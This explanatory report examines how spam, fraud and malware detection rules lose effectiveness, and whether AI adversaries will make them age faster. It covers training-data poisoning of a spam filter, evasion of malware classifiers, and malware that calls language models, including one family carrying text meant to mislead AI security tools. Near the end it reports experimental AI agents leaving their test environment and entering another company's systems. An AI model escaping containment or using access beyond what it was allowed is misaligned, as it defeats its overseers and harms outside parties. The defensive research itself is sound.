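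Letting a model label the files it is most certain about saves analysts work, but can make the model less accurate. When Minnei and colleagues tried this on Windows files, F1 fell to between 0.55 and 0.61, compared with 0.66 without retraining. The model's errors became its training data, as happens when a bank counts every declined payment as fraud. Self-labelling helped a little when analysts first labelled 1% or 2% of the files, chosen with BADGE.

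Even a few expert labels can make a large difference. McFadden and colleagues trained DRMD, an Android malware detector that learns from rewards and penalties, on the first year of each of two app collections. They then tested it on the following years, adding a fixed number of labels every month. The table shows the Area Under Time (AUT) of its F1 score.

| Labels per month | Hypercube, tested 2022–2023 | Transcendent, tested 2015–2018 |
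|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 400 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Fifty labels, less than a day's work at 80 a day, brought about two thirds of the gain from 400 labels on the Hypercube apps and almost nine tenths on the Transcendent apps. The labels mattered more than DRMD's unusual training method. Without them, DRMD beat the best conventional classifier by 5 points on Transcendent, but with 400 a month the best conventional classifier was 8 points ahead.

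### Refusing to decide

A detector can also pass unfamiliar items to a person. Transcend, a system that Jordaney and colleagues introduced in 2017, does this by checking how well each file fits the class the model assigned it. If the model labels a file as malware, Transcend measures how much the file differs from known malware, then calculates what share of the known malware is at least as unusual. If the share is 40%, the file is fairly typical of malware and the label stands. If the share is 1% and the threshold is 5%, the file goes to an analyst. Files labeled harmless go through the same check with their own threshold.

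McFadden and colleagues tested a simpler version, which set aside the apps with the least certain verdicts each month. Setting aside 400 apps a month without retraining raised DRMD's AUT from 0.61 to 0.75 on Hypercube but only from 0.58 to 0.63 on Transcendent. Adding 400 labels a month for retraining brought the scores to 0.86 and 0.77.

These gains are smaller than they look, because the score apparently counts only the apps that the detector classified. The Hypercube collection has about 4,400 apps a month, about a tenth of them malicious, so the detector set aside nearly as many apps (400) as there are malicious ones. An analyst would need five days to review them, and the developers of the harmless ones would have to wait.

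McFadden and colleagues also trained DRMD to decide when to refuse to classify an app, and retrained it on the apps it had refused. This worked badly when the penalty for refusing was high. On the Transcendent apps, the detector then refused fewer than three a month, and its AUT was 0.54, against 0.59 for the same design without retraining. A model that is confident in its wrong answers refuses few apps, so it gets few new labels to learn from. Adding other uncertain apps to the refused ones, to reach a fixed number of labels each month, solved most of this problem.

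An opponent could also abuse the refusals by submitting thousands of strange but harmless files to fill the analysts' queue and delay the review of his real malware.

### One model per malware family

In 2013, Kantchelian and colleagues proposed keeping a separate classifier for each kind of unwanted activity, such as each malware family, instead of a single classifier for all malware. When a family changes, analysts can retrain its classifier without changing the others, and a labelling error affects only one family. Labelling takes more work, because the analyst has to name the family as well as decide whether the file is malicious.

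False alarms add up across the classifiers. If each of 100 family models wrongly flags one harmless file in 10,000, and the models seldom flag the same file, together they flag about 1% of harmless files. A new family also has no model yet. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) found that in Windows data from October 2019 to September 2020, families absent from the first month made up between 2% and 23% of each later month's malware.

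Kantchelian and colleagues also described a case in which retraining doesn't help, according to *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018). If an opponent learns enough about legitimate items to imitate them perfectly, the attacks have the same features as the legitimate items, so a retrained classifier can't separate them until people find new features that differ. Sethi and Kantardzic conclude that defenders should prioritize preventing this, even if doing so makes ordinary evasion slightly easier, because they can recover from ordinary evasion by retraining.

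### Rules about behaviour

Most machine-learning malware detectors for Windows examine a file without running it, so packing the file changes much of the data they use. Trident, the system that Saul and colleagues built, also uses reports from sandboxes, isolated computers that run a program and record what it does, such as which files it deletes.

The language model Gemini 3 Pro used reports on 4,307 malicious programs to write 13,998 rules for detecting suspicious behaviour. The researchers discarded every rule that matched any of 7,006 harmless programs, failed to match the program it came from or didn't run properly, leaving 8,648. This filtering was necessary because the language model flags too many harmless programs by itself. When the researchers had it classify 1,000 reports directly, it caught 96% of the malware but also flagged 8.8% of the harmless programs. Trident classifies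 programs by majority vote among the rules, the language model and a conventional classifier that examines the file.

All the rules came from programs first seen by September 2019. The researchers tested Trident on the next 12 months and compared it with the conventional classifier alone.

| Detector | New labels per month | Detection rate | False alarms | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional classifier, frozen | none | 93.6% | 0.10% | 0.966 |
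| Conventional classifier, retrained monthly | 1% of files, about 66 | 95.8% | 0.08% | 0.978 |
| Trident, frozen | none | 96.4% | 0.03% | 0.982 |

Most of the decay came late in the year, so the averages don't show it. The frozen classifier's F1 score fell from 0.975 to 0.91 over the test, while Trident's started and ended at 0.975. The behaviour rules, with the language model deciding unclear cases, did better on new families in 11 of the 12 months. In November 2019 they missed 8% of the malware from new families, while the conventional classifier missed 47%. Saul and colleagues think this is because malware authors can easily alter a file's contents but seldom invent a new way to hide it or keep it running.

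The language model's training ended in January 2025, years after the test malware appeared, so its training data may have included information about some of these programs. To check, the researchers collected malware from 2026, wrote new rules from 4,307 samples and tested them on another 589. The rules caught 93.9%, close to the 94.2% the original rules had caught by themselves. This makes it unlikely that Trident's earlier results came merely from memorized information about old malware. But both sets of samples came from the same few months, so the check doesn't show whether the new rules would still work a year later.

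Trident also depends on malware running normally in the sandbox, but some malware detects the sandbox and does nothing suspicious, and some crashes. The reports on the malware that the rules missed were much shorter than the others. Running a program in the sandbox can take five minutes or more, which is too slow for every file a large company receives. None of the malware authors in the test knew about Trident, so the year without decay doesn't show how well it would work against authors who had studied its rules.

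### Training on attacks that haven't happened yet

A defender who could predict next month's malware could train on it in advance. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (Bošanský, Hospodková et al., 2024) gives three reasons why such prediction might be possible. A family that is spreading quickly this month will probably still be spreading next month. Malware authors copy successful techniques from one another, and when their malware is caught, they tend to make the smallest change that gets it through again.

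The researchers, most of whom worked at the antivirus company Avast, tried two ways of making the predictions. The first was adversarial training, in which they altered known malware until the current model missed it, then retrained the model on the altered examples. The second used generative adversarial networks, which pair a model that produces artificial examples with one trained to tell them from real ones. The researchers trained these networks to reproduce how a malware family had changed between two past periods, then applied the same change to the family's latest files and added the results to the training data. They could also apply one family's change to another, to imitate malware authors who copy techniques.

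Adversarial training made the models harder to evade but predicted real future malware poorly. Malware authors can evade a model in many ways, and they may not use the ones a program finds first. The generative networks did better. They raised the detection rate by up to 10% on Avast's own files, but only slightly on a public dataset.

This method needs dates and family names for the old files but no labels for the predicted ones. Earlier studies had shown that models trained on predicted attacks lost less accuracy than frozen ones. Bošanský and colleagues made a stricter comparison, testing theirs against a model that they retrained regularly, as a company would. The best figure comes from a private dataset and from selected cases, so a typical gain is probably well below 10%.

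### Accuracy and resistance to attack

A detector can keep up with new malware and still be easy to evade. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *REPLICANT*, named after their program for altering Android malware automatically. They trained seven types of classifier on apps from one year and tracked the classifiers' performance for up to three years. The table shows the average AUT of the F1 score and the share of malicious apps that the program could alter to evade detection. The program had either full access to the classifier or access only to its verdicts.

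| How the defender maintained the classifier | AUT of F1 | Attack success, full access | Attack success, verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.27 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning, 400 labels a month | 0.50 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training once, at the start | 0.30 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then active learning | 0.48 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Both together every month | 0.49 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

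Active learning nearly doubled the accuracy score but left the classifiers almost as easy to evade as before. Adversarial training stopped nearly all the attacks but did little against ordinary drift. A classifier hardened once and then updated only with real malware lost some of its resistance. Only the combined method, which adds freshly altered malware to every month's update, did well on both measures.

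Even the best methods have low accuracy scores. One reason is that an app counted as malware here if as few as two antivirus engines flagged it, while the DRMD tests on the same collection required four. The lower threshold brings in harder cases, so the difference between the 0.50 here and DRMD's 0.77 doesn't show that one method is better.

The near-zero attack rates need more caution, because the attacking program was trained before the test and didn't adapt to the hardened classifiers. When the researchers retrained it from scratch against classifiers hardened only by adversarial training, it succeeded with 9.9% of apps. In another test, they trained the classifiers against only half of the program's techniques for altering apps. The program succeeded with 8.7% of apps when limited to that half, and with 91.3% when it could use all its techniques. Adversarial training therefore protects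 well against the kinds of changes the defender anticipates, but poorly against others.

It also has a price in accuracy. In the first month after training, it lowered the average F1 score from 0.80 to 0.75.

### Opponents who supply the training data

Regular retraining lets opponents choose some of the examples a filter learns from. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed how much damage this can do to the SpamBayes filter. It assumed that an organization retrains the filter regularly, for example every week, on all the mail its members receive. The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words. Even a careful person will correctly label these messages as spam, and the filter then learns that ordinary words are signs of spam.

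SpamBayes bases a word's score on how common it is in each kind of mail:

score = share of spam with the word / (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word)

Suppose an organization trains the filter on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and "quarterly" appears in 2 of the spam messages and 20 of the legitimate ones. The word's score is 0.04% / (0.04% + 0.4%) = 0.09, which is good evidence that a message is legitimate. If the attacker adds 101 messages containing the word to the spam training set, it appears in 103 of 5,101 spam messages, or 2.02%. Its score rises to 0.83, and it now counts against every legitimate message that contains it. The scores of common words change less, because the 101 messages add little to the number of spam messages that already contain them.

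In the experiment, the attack messages made up 1% of the training mail and contained 90,000 words that are frequent in online discussion groups. After retraining, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, and Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would then gain nothing from it. The attack was conspicuous despite its small share of the mail, because the messages were so long. At 2% of the mail, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other messages combined. A limit on message length might have stopped them.

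A narrower attack is harder to notice. An attacker who wants to keep a competitor's bid from reaching a customer sends the customer spam containing words he expects in the bid. Nelson and colleagues added 300 such messages to an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker correctly guessed only 30% of the words, 60% of the target messages were no longer classified as legitimate.

They tested two defences. The first checks how each new message would affect the filter before adding it to the training data. It trains a small filter with and without the message, compares how many of 50 other messages each version classifies correctly, and repeats this five times with different mail. It then leaves out messages that reduce accuracy too much. This caught every message from the broad attack and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the narrow attack, which affected only the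 classification of a message that hadn't arrived yet. No one tested it against an attacker who kept the harm from each message just below the cutoff.

The other defence adjusts the filter's thresholds after each retraining. The attack raises the scores of both legitimate mail and spam, so a higher threshold might still separate them. With this defence, the filter no longer classified any legitimate message as spam. But it marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when the attack made up only 1% of the training mail, so users would have had to sort it themselves.

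### Keeping old rules beside new ones

Old rules can be worth keeping because opponents sometimes return to abandoned tricks, and a rule that rarely matches may be what deters them. Common methods for handling concept drift don't account for this. Bošanský and colleagues describe systems that run several classifiers trained on different periods, give more weight to those that have done well recently, and eventually drop the worst. A spammer who waits long enough can then reuse the tricks that the dropped classifier used to catch.

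An old rule that matches nothing uses little computing time, so false alarms are a better reason to retire a rule than catching few attacks. Old rules still need monitoring because they can suddenly start matching legitimate items, as SpamAssassin's date rule did in 2010.

There is less reason to keep old training data than old rules, because old examples can pull a single model toward attacks that have since disappeared. When DRMD switched to retraining only on the most recent apps, the AUT rose in all four tests, by 0.3 to 15 points. However, the detector also referred more apps for labelling, in one case 947 a month instead of 345, and the extra labels may explain much of the gain. To avoid choosing between old and recent data, a defender can train a new model on recent data and keep the old one running beside it, but must then deal with false alarms from both.

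### Hiding rules from opponents

Antivirus companies keep the rules on their own servers secret, and the REPLICANT experiments indicate how much such secrecy helps against an automated attacker. The attacking program first practised on its own classifier. For each app, it then either tried up to 20 versions against the hidden detector, receiving only the verdicts, or sent a version it had prepared in advance.

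| How the practice classifier compared with the target | Success when the attacker sees verdicts | Success with versions prepared in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Same design, features and training year | 96.6% | 59.4% |
| Different in all three | 73.0% | 41.3% |
| Average of all combinations | 78.8% | 43.3% |

Keeping the design, features and training period secret would thus cut attackers' success rate from about 97% to 73%, and withholding the verdicts as well would cut it to 41%. These figures cover only apps that every classifier had detected before the changes, so they exclude malware that would have got through anyway.

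Verdicts are harder to hide, since a fraudster sees at once whether his payment went through and a spammer can check a test account. A limit on attempts would have to be very strict to slow the attacker down, because the program needed an average of only 7.4 attempts per app. Strict limits and delayed verdicts would also inconvenience honest developers and customers, who can't complain until they know that a detector has blocked them.

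Secrecy also makes it hard to predict from a rule's past record how long it will keep working. A hidden rule may work for years because opponents don't know what it tests, then lose most of its effectiveness within days of a leak.

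## AI adversaries and rules fixed in advance

A detection rule works until opponents find a way past it, and AI could help them find one sooner. An AI adversary may be a criminal who uses a language model to adapt attacks, or an AI system that attacks without a person directing each step. By late 2026 Google had found examples of both. Published evidence shows that AI has made attacks faster, but there is much less evidence on whether it helps attackers get past detection rules.

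### Malware that calls a language model

Google Threat Intelligence Group tracks criminal and government hackers. In November 2025, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described the first malware that Google had seen call a language model while running. The May 2026 edition added more examples. The table lists seven malware families from the two reports.

| Malware | How it uses AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
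| PROMPTFLUX | Asks Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Has a model write malicious scripts as it runs | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Has a model write the commands that collect a victim's documents | In use |
| QUIETVAULT | Uses AI tools on the victim's computer to search for secrets | In use |
| FRUITSHELL | Contains text meant to mislead AI security tools | In use |
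| CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM | Contain decoy code that a language model wrote | In use |

PROMPTFLUX is the only one whose author meant it to rewrite itself. The 2025 report's summary suggests that PROMPTSTEAL also disguises its own code as it runs, and Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) repeated this, but the report's detailed description mentions only added obfuscation in newer samples. The Russian government-backed group APT28 used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine, the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

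One version of PROMPTFLUX asks Gemini to rewrite the malware's entire code every hour. Google found no sign that anyone had used PROMPTFLUX in a real attack, so the hourly schedule doesn't show that signatures now have a half-life of an hour. Google judged that the program was still in development and couldn't yet compromise a device, and in some samples the developer had switched off the rewriting function. Even a finished version would have threatened mainly the narrowest signatures, which were short-lived long before malware could call a language model.

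PROMPTFLUX also had to contact Gemini, which helped Google find it. According to Axios, the researchers were searching files uploaded to VirusTotal for code that called the model. The malware's author was uploading new versions there, probably to see whether antivirus engines would catch them.

CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM avoid this problem because a model apparently wrote their decoy code before the attack. Hackers linked to Russia have used both against Ukrainian organizations. Google doesn't report how many security products missed them, so we know that the attackers thought the decoy code was worth adding, but not whether it worked. In Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026), John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, called malware of this general kind "mostly experimental". He said Google was watching for attackers to find something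 that works at scale.

### Faster attacks in 2026

Later in 2026, Google began to report attacks in which AI agents carried out whole stages. CyberInsider describes one criminal who used several agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in less than six hours. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* reports that attackers, probably with a language model's help, began a campaign against hundreds of organizations four days after two flaws in a print server were disclosed.

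Google also found a server on which AI agents turned newly released patches into working attacks and launched them. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google had never before seen attackers automate both steps without human involvement. The FBI warned about ARTEX, a free security-testing program that attackers had used since at least August. *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (ETV Bharat, 2026) quotes the bureau as saying that ARTEX automates several phases of an intrusion "at machine speed".

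These cases show how quickly attackers exploit known weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software, but not how quickly they escape a detection rule. Google found that the agents "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch. It expects them to become stealthier as the models improve.

IT-Administrator adds that the agents can write attack code for a single use and change tactics based on a target's responses. A list of file hashes is useless against code used only once, but a rule that looks for the agents' unusual traffic might catch all of them.

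Trends in general cyber capability don't show how quickly AI systems evade detection either. The UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 on how fast autonomous AI systems were improving at cyber tasks, but it measured the length of the tasks they could complete.

### Detection in laboratory tests

*MalGEN* (2025) submitted malware written by language models to VirusTotal, which by then combined more than 75 antivirus engines. Between 43% and 48% of the samples set off no engine, depending on the model that wrote them, and the average sample set off 4% to 7% of engines. By comparison, the ten known malware programs that *LLMalMorph* (2025) rewrote with language models had VirusTotal detection rates of 59% to 83% before the rewriting.

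The gap shows that the engines recognize known programs far better than new ones. It doesn't show how much the language models contributed, because new malware from a human author might also have set off few engines. The MalGEN samples also can't show decay, because the programs were new and there were no earlier rules for them that could stop working. A full security product might have done better than VirusTotal's engines by watching the programs run, as Panda's did in AV-Comparatives' March 2026 test.

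The APT Detection Coverage study (AV-Comparatives, 2026) tested 14 consumer products on 7,579 known malware files from 126 hacking groups, many of them involved in espionage. Every product stopped more than 99% of the original files when it could monitor them as they ran. AV-Comparatives then altered files without changing what they did, and some products detected fewer of them. It did not announce the size of the drop. The 99% figure covers only the original files, so the study supports rules about behaviour only indirectly.

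AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) reports a test of 14 business security products against 50 simulated intrusions, several of which the laboratory built with AI-assisted techniques. Each intrusion ran from a phishing message to the theft of data. Eleven products reached the 92% score needed for the top award.

That is good evidence that AI-built attacks don't automatically defeat current products. But the announcement gives no separate score for those attacks, and vendors could update their products until the test began in May. The test also used a fixed list of intrusions. An opponent who failed would try something else, and the result doesn't show how many more attempts he would need to succeed.

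Defenders can use language models too, but a language model's training goes out of date, as any other model's does. Chawla and Prasad (2026), in *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models*, trained one on examples of harmless and malicious code. It did much better than the same kind of model without this training, but its performance fell notably on newer malware.

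None of these tests compares how long the same fixed rule lasts against opponents with and without AI. Until someone runs that comparison, any figure for how much AI shortens a rule's life has to be a modeled estimate.

### Why a hundredfold speed-up may only halve the cycle

An opponent goes through four steps, from noticing the failure to sending out a new version, and AI doesn't speed them all up equally. Suppose one cycle takes an attacker ten days: four to learn that a rule is blocking him, four to design a new version, one to test it and one to deploy it. The table shows what happens if AI makes design and testing 100 times faster, and if the attacker can also test privately without waiting for feedback.

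| Step | Without AI | Design and testing 100 times faster | Private testing as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 4 days | 4 days | none |
| Design | 4 days | 0.04 days | 0.04 days |
| Testing | 1 day | 0.01 days | 0.01 days |
| Deployment | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
| Total | 10 days | 5.05 days | 1.05 days |

The hundredfold speed-up only halves the cycle, and a millionfold speed-up would do hardly any better, because the five days of waiting and deployment would remain. Removing the wait for feedback then cuts the cycle to just over a fifth of its remaining length, without making the attacker's AI more capable.

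Feedback matters even more when escape takes several rounds. An attacker who needs seven rounds before deploying anything takes 64 days without AI and about 29 with it. With private testing, he takes less than a day and a half. Seven rounds is realistic for a weak rule, since the REPLICANT program needed an average of 7.4 attempts to disguise an app.

If a rule's half-life shrinks in proportion to the single cycle in the table, a 30-day half-life becomes about 15 days with AI and about 3 days with private testing. With weekly updates, the rule's average detection rate, calculated with the average-detection formula, would then be 85% of its starting rate with AI and 51% with private testing, compared with 92% at the 30-day half-life. If the half-life had shrunk a hundredfold, the average would be 6% of the starting rate.

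The real steps may be shorter than the invented ones. The criminal who built and launched an operation in six hours designed, tested and deployed it within that time. A four-day wait for feedback would lengthen his cycle from six hours to 4.25 days. Faster deployment therefore makes the wait an even larger part of the total.

AI might also shorten the time before an attacker learns that an attack has failed. If he learns late because he checks his results only twice a week, software that checks continuously would help him. It wouldn't help if the defender delays the verdict or never shows it. Hiding rules and verdicts may help more against an AI adversary than against a human one, because a human has to spend days on design anyway.

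There is some evidence that attackers want to test in private. Google reported in May 2026 that some were experimenting with AI agents alongside deliberately vulnerable practice systems, which suggested an interest in refining attacks before using them. This testing concerned whether the attacks worked, not whether they escaped detection. PROMPTFLUX's author, by contrast, tested where Google could watch.

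### Responses authorised in advance

A pre-authorised response is a defensive action, approved in advance, that a system takes automatically when a rule is triggered. For example, a bank's software may freeze a card, or a company's software may disconnect a computer from the network. The argument for such responses grows stronger as attacks get faster. If an intruder needs one hour to complete an attack and security staff need three to approve a response, the response comes too late.

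Organizations usually authorize automated responses based on performance figures that go out of date. Suppose a manufacturer allows its security system to disconnect a factory whenever a rule detects ransomware. When the managers sign the order in January, the rule catches 90% of test attacks and raises one false alarm every three months. By December the rule may catch half as many attacks and raise more false alarms, but the order still allows the system to disconnect the factory.

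Spam filters also act automatically, so their record is relevant here. But pre-authorised responses to intrusions may differ from spam filtering in how often attacks occur, how much harm one successful attack does, and what an opponent can gain by triggering the rule.

### Attacks too rare to reveal decay

A mail provider that handles thousands of spam messages an hour would notice almost at once if detection fell from 90% to 45%, provided users report what gets through. The factory might face three serious attacks a year. If the rule catches two and misses one, the managers have learned almost nothing about whether it still works as well, because that result has a probability of 24% if the rule still catches 90% of attacks and 33% if it catches only 45%.

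Ten attacks would be enough to tell a sound rule from a decayed one fairly well. Treating seven or fewer catches as a sign of decay would wrongly flag a sound rule 7% of the time and miss the decay 3% of the time. But ten attacks would take more than three years, and the rule could change many times in that period.

Defenders also learn late about attacks they miss. AV-Comparatives cites research that found breaches take an average of about 241 days from intrusion to containment. Banks face a similar delay with fraud, but they see many more cases.

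Rarity is less of a problem for defenders who pool their records. The APT study has 7,579 files, or about 60 per group, far more than most single victims would ever see. Security companies can count attacks across all their customers, and defenders can test a rule with simulated intrusions, like those of AV-Comparatives, without waiting for a real one.

Neither source covers an attack made for one target, because pooled records contain only attacks that someone has found, and testers can simulate only attacks they have thought of. The objection is therefore weak when attackers use popular tools such as ARTEX against many organizations, but strong when a careful opponent uses a method only once.

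### When one success is enough

A spam filter that catches 99% of spam is good because a single missed message does little harm, but an intruder may need only one success. AI makes it easy to try more times. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300.

However, attempts against the same rule are rarely independent. If the rule tests for something the attack can't do without, the three-hundredth attempt will fail for the same reason as the first. If the defender shuts the intruder out after the first detection, the intruder never gets to make the other 299. The calculation applies to an opponent who can try many different methods without consequences, or who attacks many organizations and doesn't care which one he gets into.

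A long attack also gives the defender several chances to catch it. The intrusions in the AV-Comparatives test went through phishing, gaining higher access rights, spreading to other computers and stealing data. Suppose a rule at each stage catches the intruder half the time. If the rules fail independently, the intruder gets past all four about 6% of the time, but if they all fail together because one disguise defeats them all, that rises to 50%. Several mediocre rules can therefore protect better than one good rule, as long as they don't all depend on the same feature.

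Detecting an attack early helps only if the response comes before the attack's next stage. This makes a pre-authorised response more valuable, even when each rule has lost some of its effectiveness.

If the 92% threshold for the top award in the AV-Comparatives test were a simple share of intrusions, a product could fail against four of the 50 and still earn the award. That failure rate would be excellent for a spam filter, but an opponent who found one of those four methods could use it until someone noticed.

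### Setting off the response on purpose

A spammer rarely benefits when a filter blocks a message, but an intruder who wants to shut down a factory might benefit from a rule that makes it disconnect itself. He only has to produce something that matches the rule, rather than evade it.

A rule can stop catching real attacks and still be as easy for opponents to trigger as when it was new. A signature for last year's ransomware may miss every current version but still fire on a copy of the old one. SpamAssassin's test string shows how easily an exact rule can be set off when anyone can read it.

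To see how this affects the value of a response, suppose the factory faces one attack every two years that would cost $2 million. Each needless shutdown costs $50,000, and four happen by accident each year. An opponent then causes another 12.

| | New rule, catches 80% | Decayed rule, catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Average losses prevented per year | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of 4 accidental shutdowns | $200,000 | $200,000 |
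| Net benefit without deliberate triggering | $600,000 | $0 |
| Cost of 12 deliberate shutdowns | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Net benefit with deliberate triggering | $0 | −$600,000 |

In this example, either decay or deliberate triggering alone would wipe out the benefit, and together they would make the response a serious liability. A test that measured only the detection rate would miss the deliberate triggering.

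The best experimental evidence comes from spam filtering. Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker could corrupt a filter's training data to make it block legitimate mail, even a particular competitor's bid. Corrupting training data is harder than triggering an existing rule.

The closest real case to deliberate triggering is the March 2026 attack on Stryker, a maker of medical devices. AV-Comparatives' *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* (2026) recounts how hackers linked to Iran got inside the company and set off factory resets on more than 200,000 devices in 79 countries. Order processing, production and shipping stopped for days. The case shows how much damage an organization's own built-in actions can do, but the account doesn't suggest that the hackers tricked a detection rule, which deliberate triggering also requires.

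Triggering false shutdowns also carries risks for the opponent. Each one gives investigators something to examine, and after two or three the managers will probably switch off the response. That stops an opponent who wants to cause repeated shutdowns, but it helps one who wants the defence disabled before launching a real attack.

Managers can reduce the risk by allowing automatic action only where a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse. An opponent gains much less by tricking the system into disconnecting one computer for ten minutes than by tricking it into disconnecting a factory. A daily limit on automatic shutdowns also limits the damage, but an opponent who knows the limit can trigger enough shutdowns to reach it and then attack.

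In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues argue that AI agents are changing cyber operations faster than institutions are developing the means to deploy them responsibly, which creates a "control deficit". They write about AI agents in general, but a response that nobody has reviewed since its approval is a simple example of that deficit.

### Will rules age at machine speed?

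Pessimists can argue that a rule written before a contest is already out of date when the contest begins, because it reflects attacks that somebody has already seen, and an AI adversary can begin with something new. Consistent with this, Chawla and Prasad found that even a detector built on a language model did worse on malware newer than its training data. Markovic reports that attackers exploited 22 previously unknown software flaws in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. Nobody could have written a rule naming those flaws in advance. IT-Administrator notes that the monthly average for 2026 was 11, so August may have been exceptional.

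An older rule may catch an intruder who enters through an unknown flaw, because he still has to find the data and send it out, and he may do that in familiar ways.

In Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*, Hultquist says that defenders who rely on manual effort risk falling behind and will have to "embrace agentic defense". His evidence supports the first claim for attacks on known weaknesses, but it doesn't show that detection rules are losing effectiveness faster. Google announced an AI defence product along with the report, so it has an interest in defenders adopting such tools.

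Andreas Clementi, the head of AV-Comparatives, is more optimistic. He says that machine learning has shaped security products for two decades and that the 2026 test shows "strong protection" already exists against attacks built with AI. That is true of the 11 products and the attacks they faced, but the test provides little evidence about rules that nobody updates.

A better argument for optimism is that some rules target things an attack has to do. Language models can now do the rewriting that Graham thought would be too laborious for spammers, but spam must still give buyers a way to reach the seller. Similarly, Saul and colleagues think their behaviour rules did well in a year-long test without updates because malware authors seldom invent new ways to hide a program or keep it running.

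The main uncertainty in this argument is whether attackers seldom avoid the behaviour a rule detects because it is hard or because they haven't needed to. If it is only hard, a capable AI system might make it easy. If the attack is impossible without that behaviour, AI won't help, unless harmless programs behave the same way and the defender has to allow it. For example, a rule against reading and copying thousands of files would also stop backup software.

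Optimists can also point out that many attackers adapt slowly or never, as Calais Guerra and colleagues inferred about spammers. Suppose a rule catches 90% of attacks at first, and its catch rate against ordinary opponents halves every 60 days. After 30 days it catches 64% of their attacks. If a fifth of attacks come from opponents with AI, against whom the catch rate halves every three days, the rule still catches 51% of all attacks after 30 days.

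That average is reassuring for a mail provider, but not for a company that fears one capable intruder, because the same rule now catches only about 0.1% of attacks from the fast opponents.

The group of attackers who adapt slowly may also shrink. Mason suspected that many spammers kept old habits because their pirated mailing software got no updates. According to the FBI, ARTEX lets people with minimal technical skill run complex attacks. If such tools update themselves, their users will adapt without knowing that a rule existed. Reliance on shared tools can also help defenders, because one rule that detects the traces of a popular tool could catch many attackers at once until the developers change the tool.

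Defenders can automate updates too, but as with attackers, automation speeds up only some of the steps. Suppose a security company takes three days to obtain an example of a new attack, two to write a rule, one to test it for false alarms and one to distribute it. Making the writing and testing 100 times faster cuts the cycle from seven days to about four. To gain much more, the company has to find new attacks sooner, which is easier as long as attackers' AI agents remain conspicuous. If no person checks the automated system, the company also has to guard against opponents feeding it false examples.

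How much an opponent gains from designing attacks faster also depends on whether he can test them privately. With his own copy of a rule, he can test and revise an attack several times before the defender sees the first example. If he can only test attacks against the live system, each attempt gives the defender an example to use in writing the next rule.

### What carries over from spam, fraud and malware

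Some findings carry over because they don't depend on who the opponent is. A file hash fails against a changed file whether a person, a simple program or a language model made the change. An opponent who sees a detector's verdicts will do better than one who doesn't. When defenders learn about missed attacks late, the delay hides decay in an intrusion detector as it does in a fraud model. A test that mixes old and new attacks at random will make any detector seem to last longer than it does.

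The relation between update interval and half-life also applies to AI adversaries, but the half-lives themselves don't. The rough estimate of nearly five years for a whole SpamAssassin release reflects the behavior of thousands of spammers, most of whom probably weren't trying to beat that filter. Some malware classifiers also declined slowly, but attackers were mostly trying to get past other products. Applying these figures to a rule that one AI system is studying would be an analogy, and would probably overestimate how long the rule would last.

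The floors below which effectiveness stopped falling are also an analogy. About a fifth of spam stayed "classical" because some senders had no reason to change, but a single determined opponent may change all of its attacks. A floor has a good chance of lasting only if it depends on something the attack can't work without, and defenders would have to establish that separately for each kind of attack.

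Evasion can cost spammers and card thieves money, which limits how far they adapt. The same limit applies to criminals who use AI, but perhaps not to every AI adversary, because an AI system may have no such losses to weigh. In July 2026, according to Khaama Press, OpenAI's experimental agents left their testing environment and got into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI development platform. The agents had nothing to sell, so what spammers and fraudsters found too expensive is a poor guide to what such a system would try.
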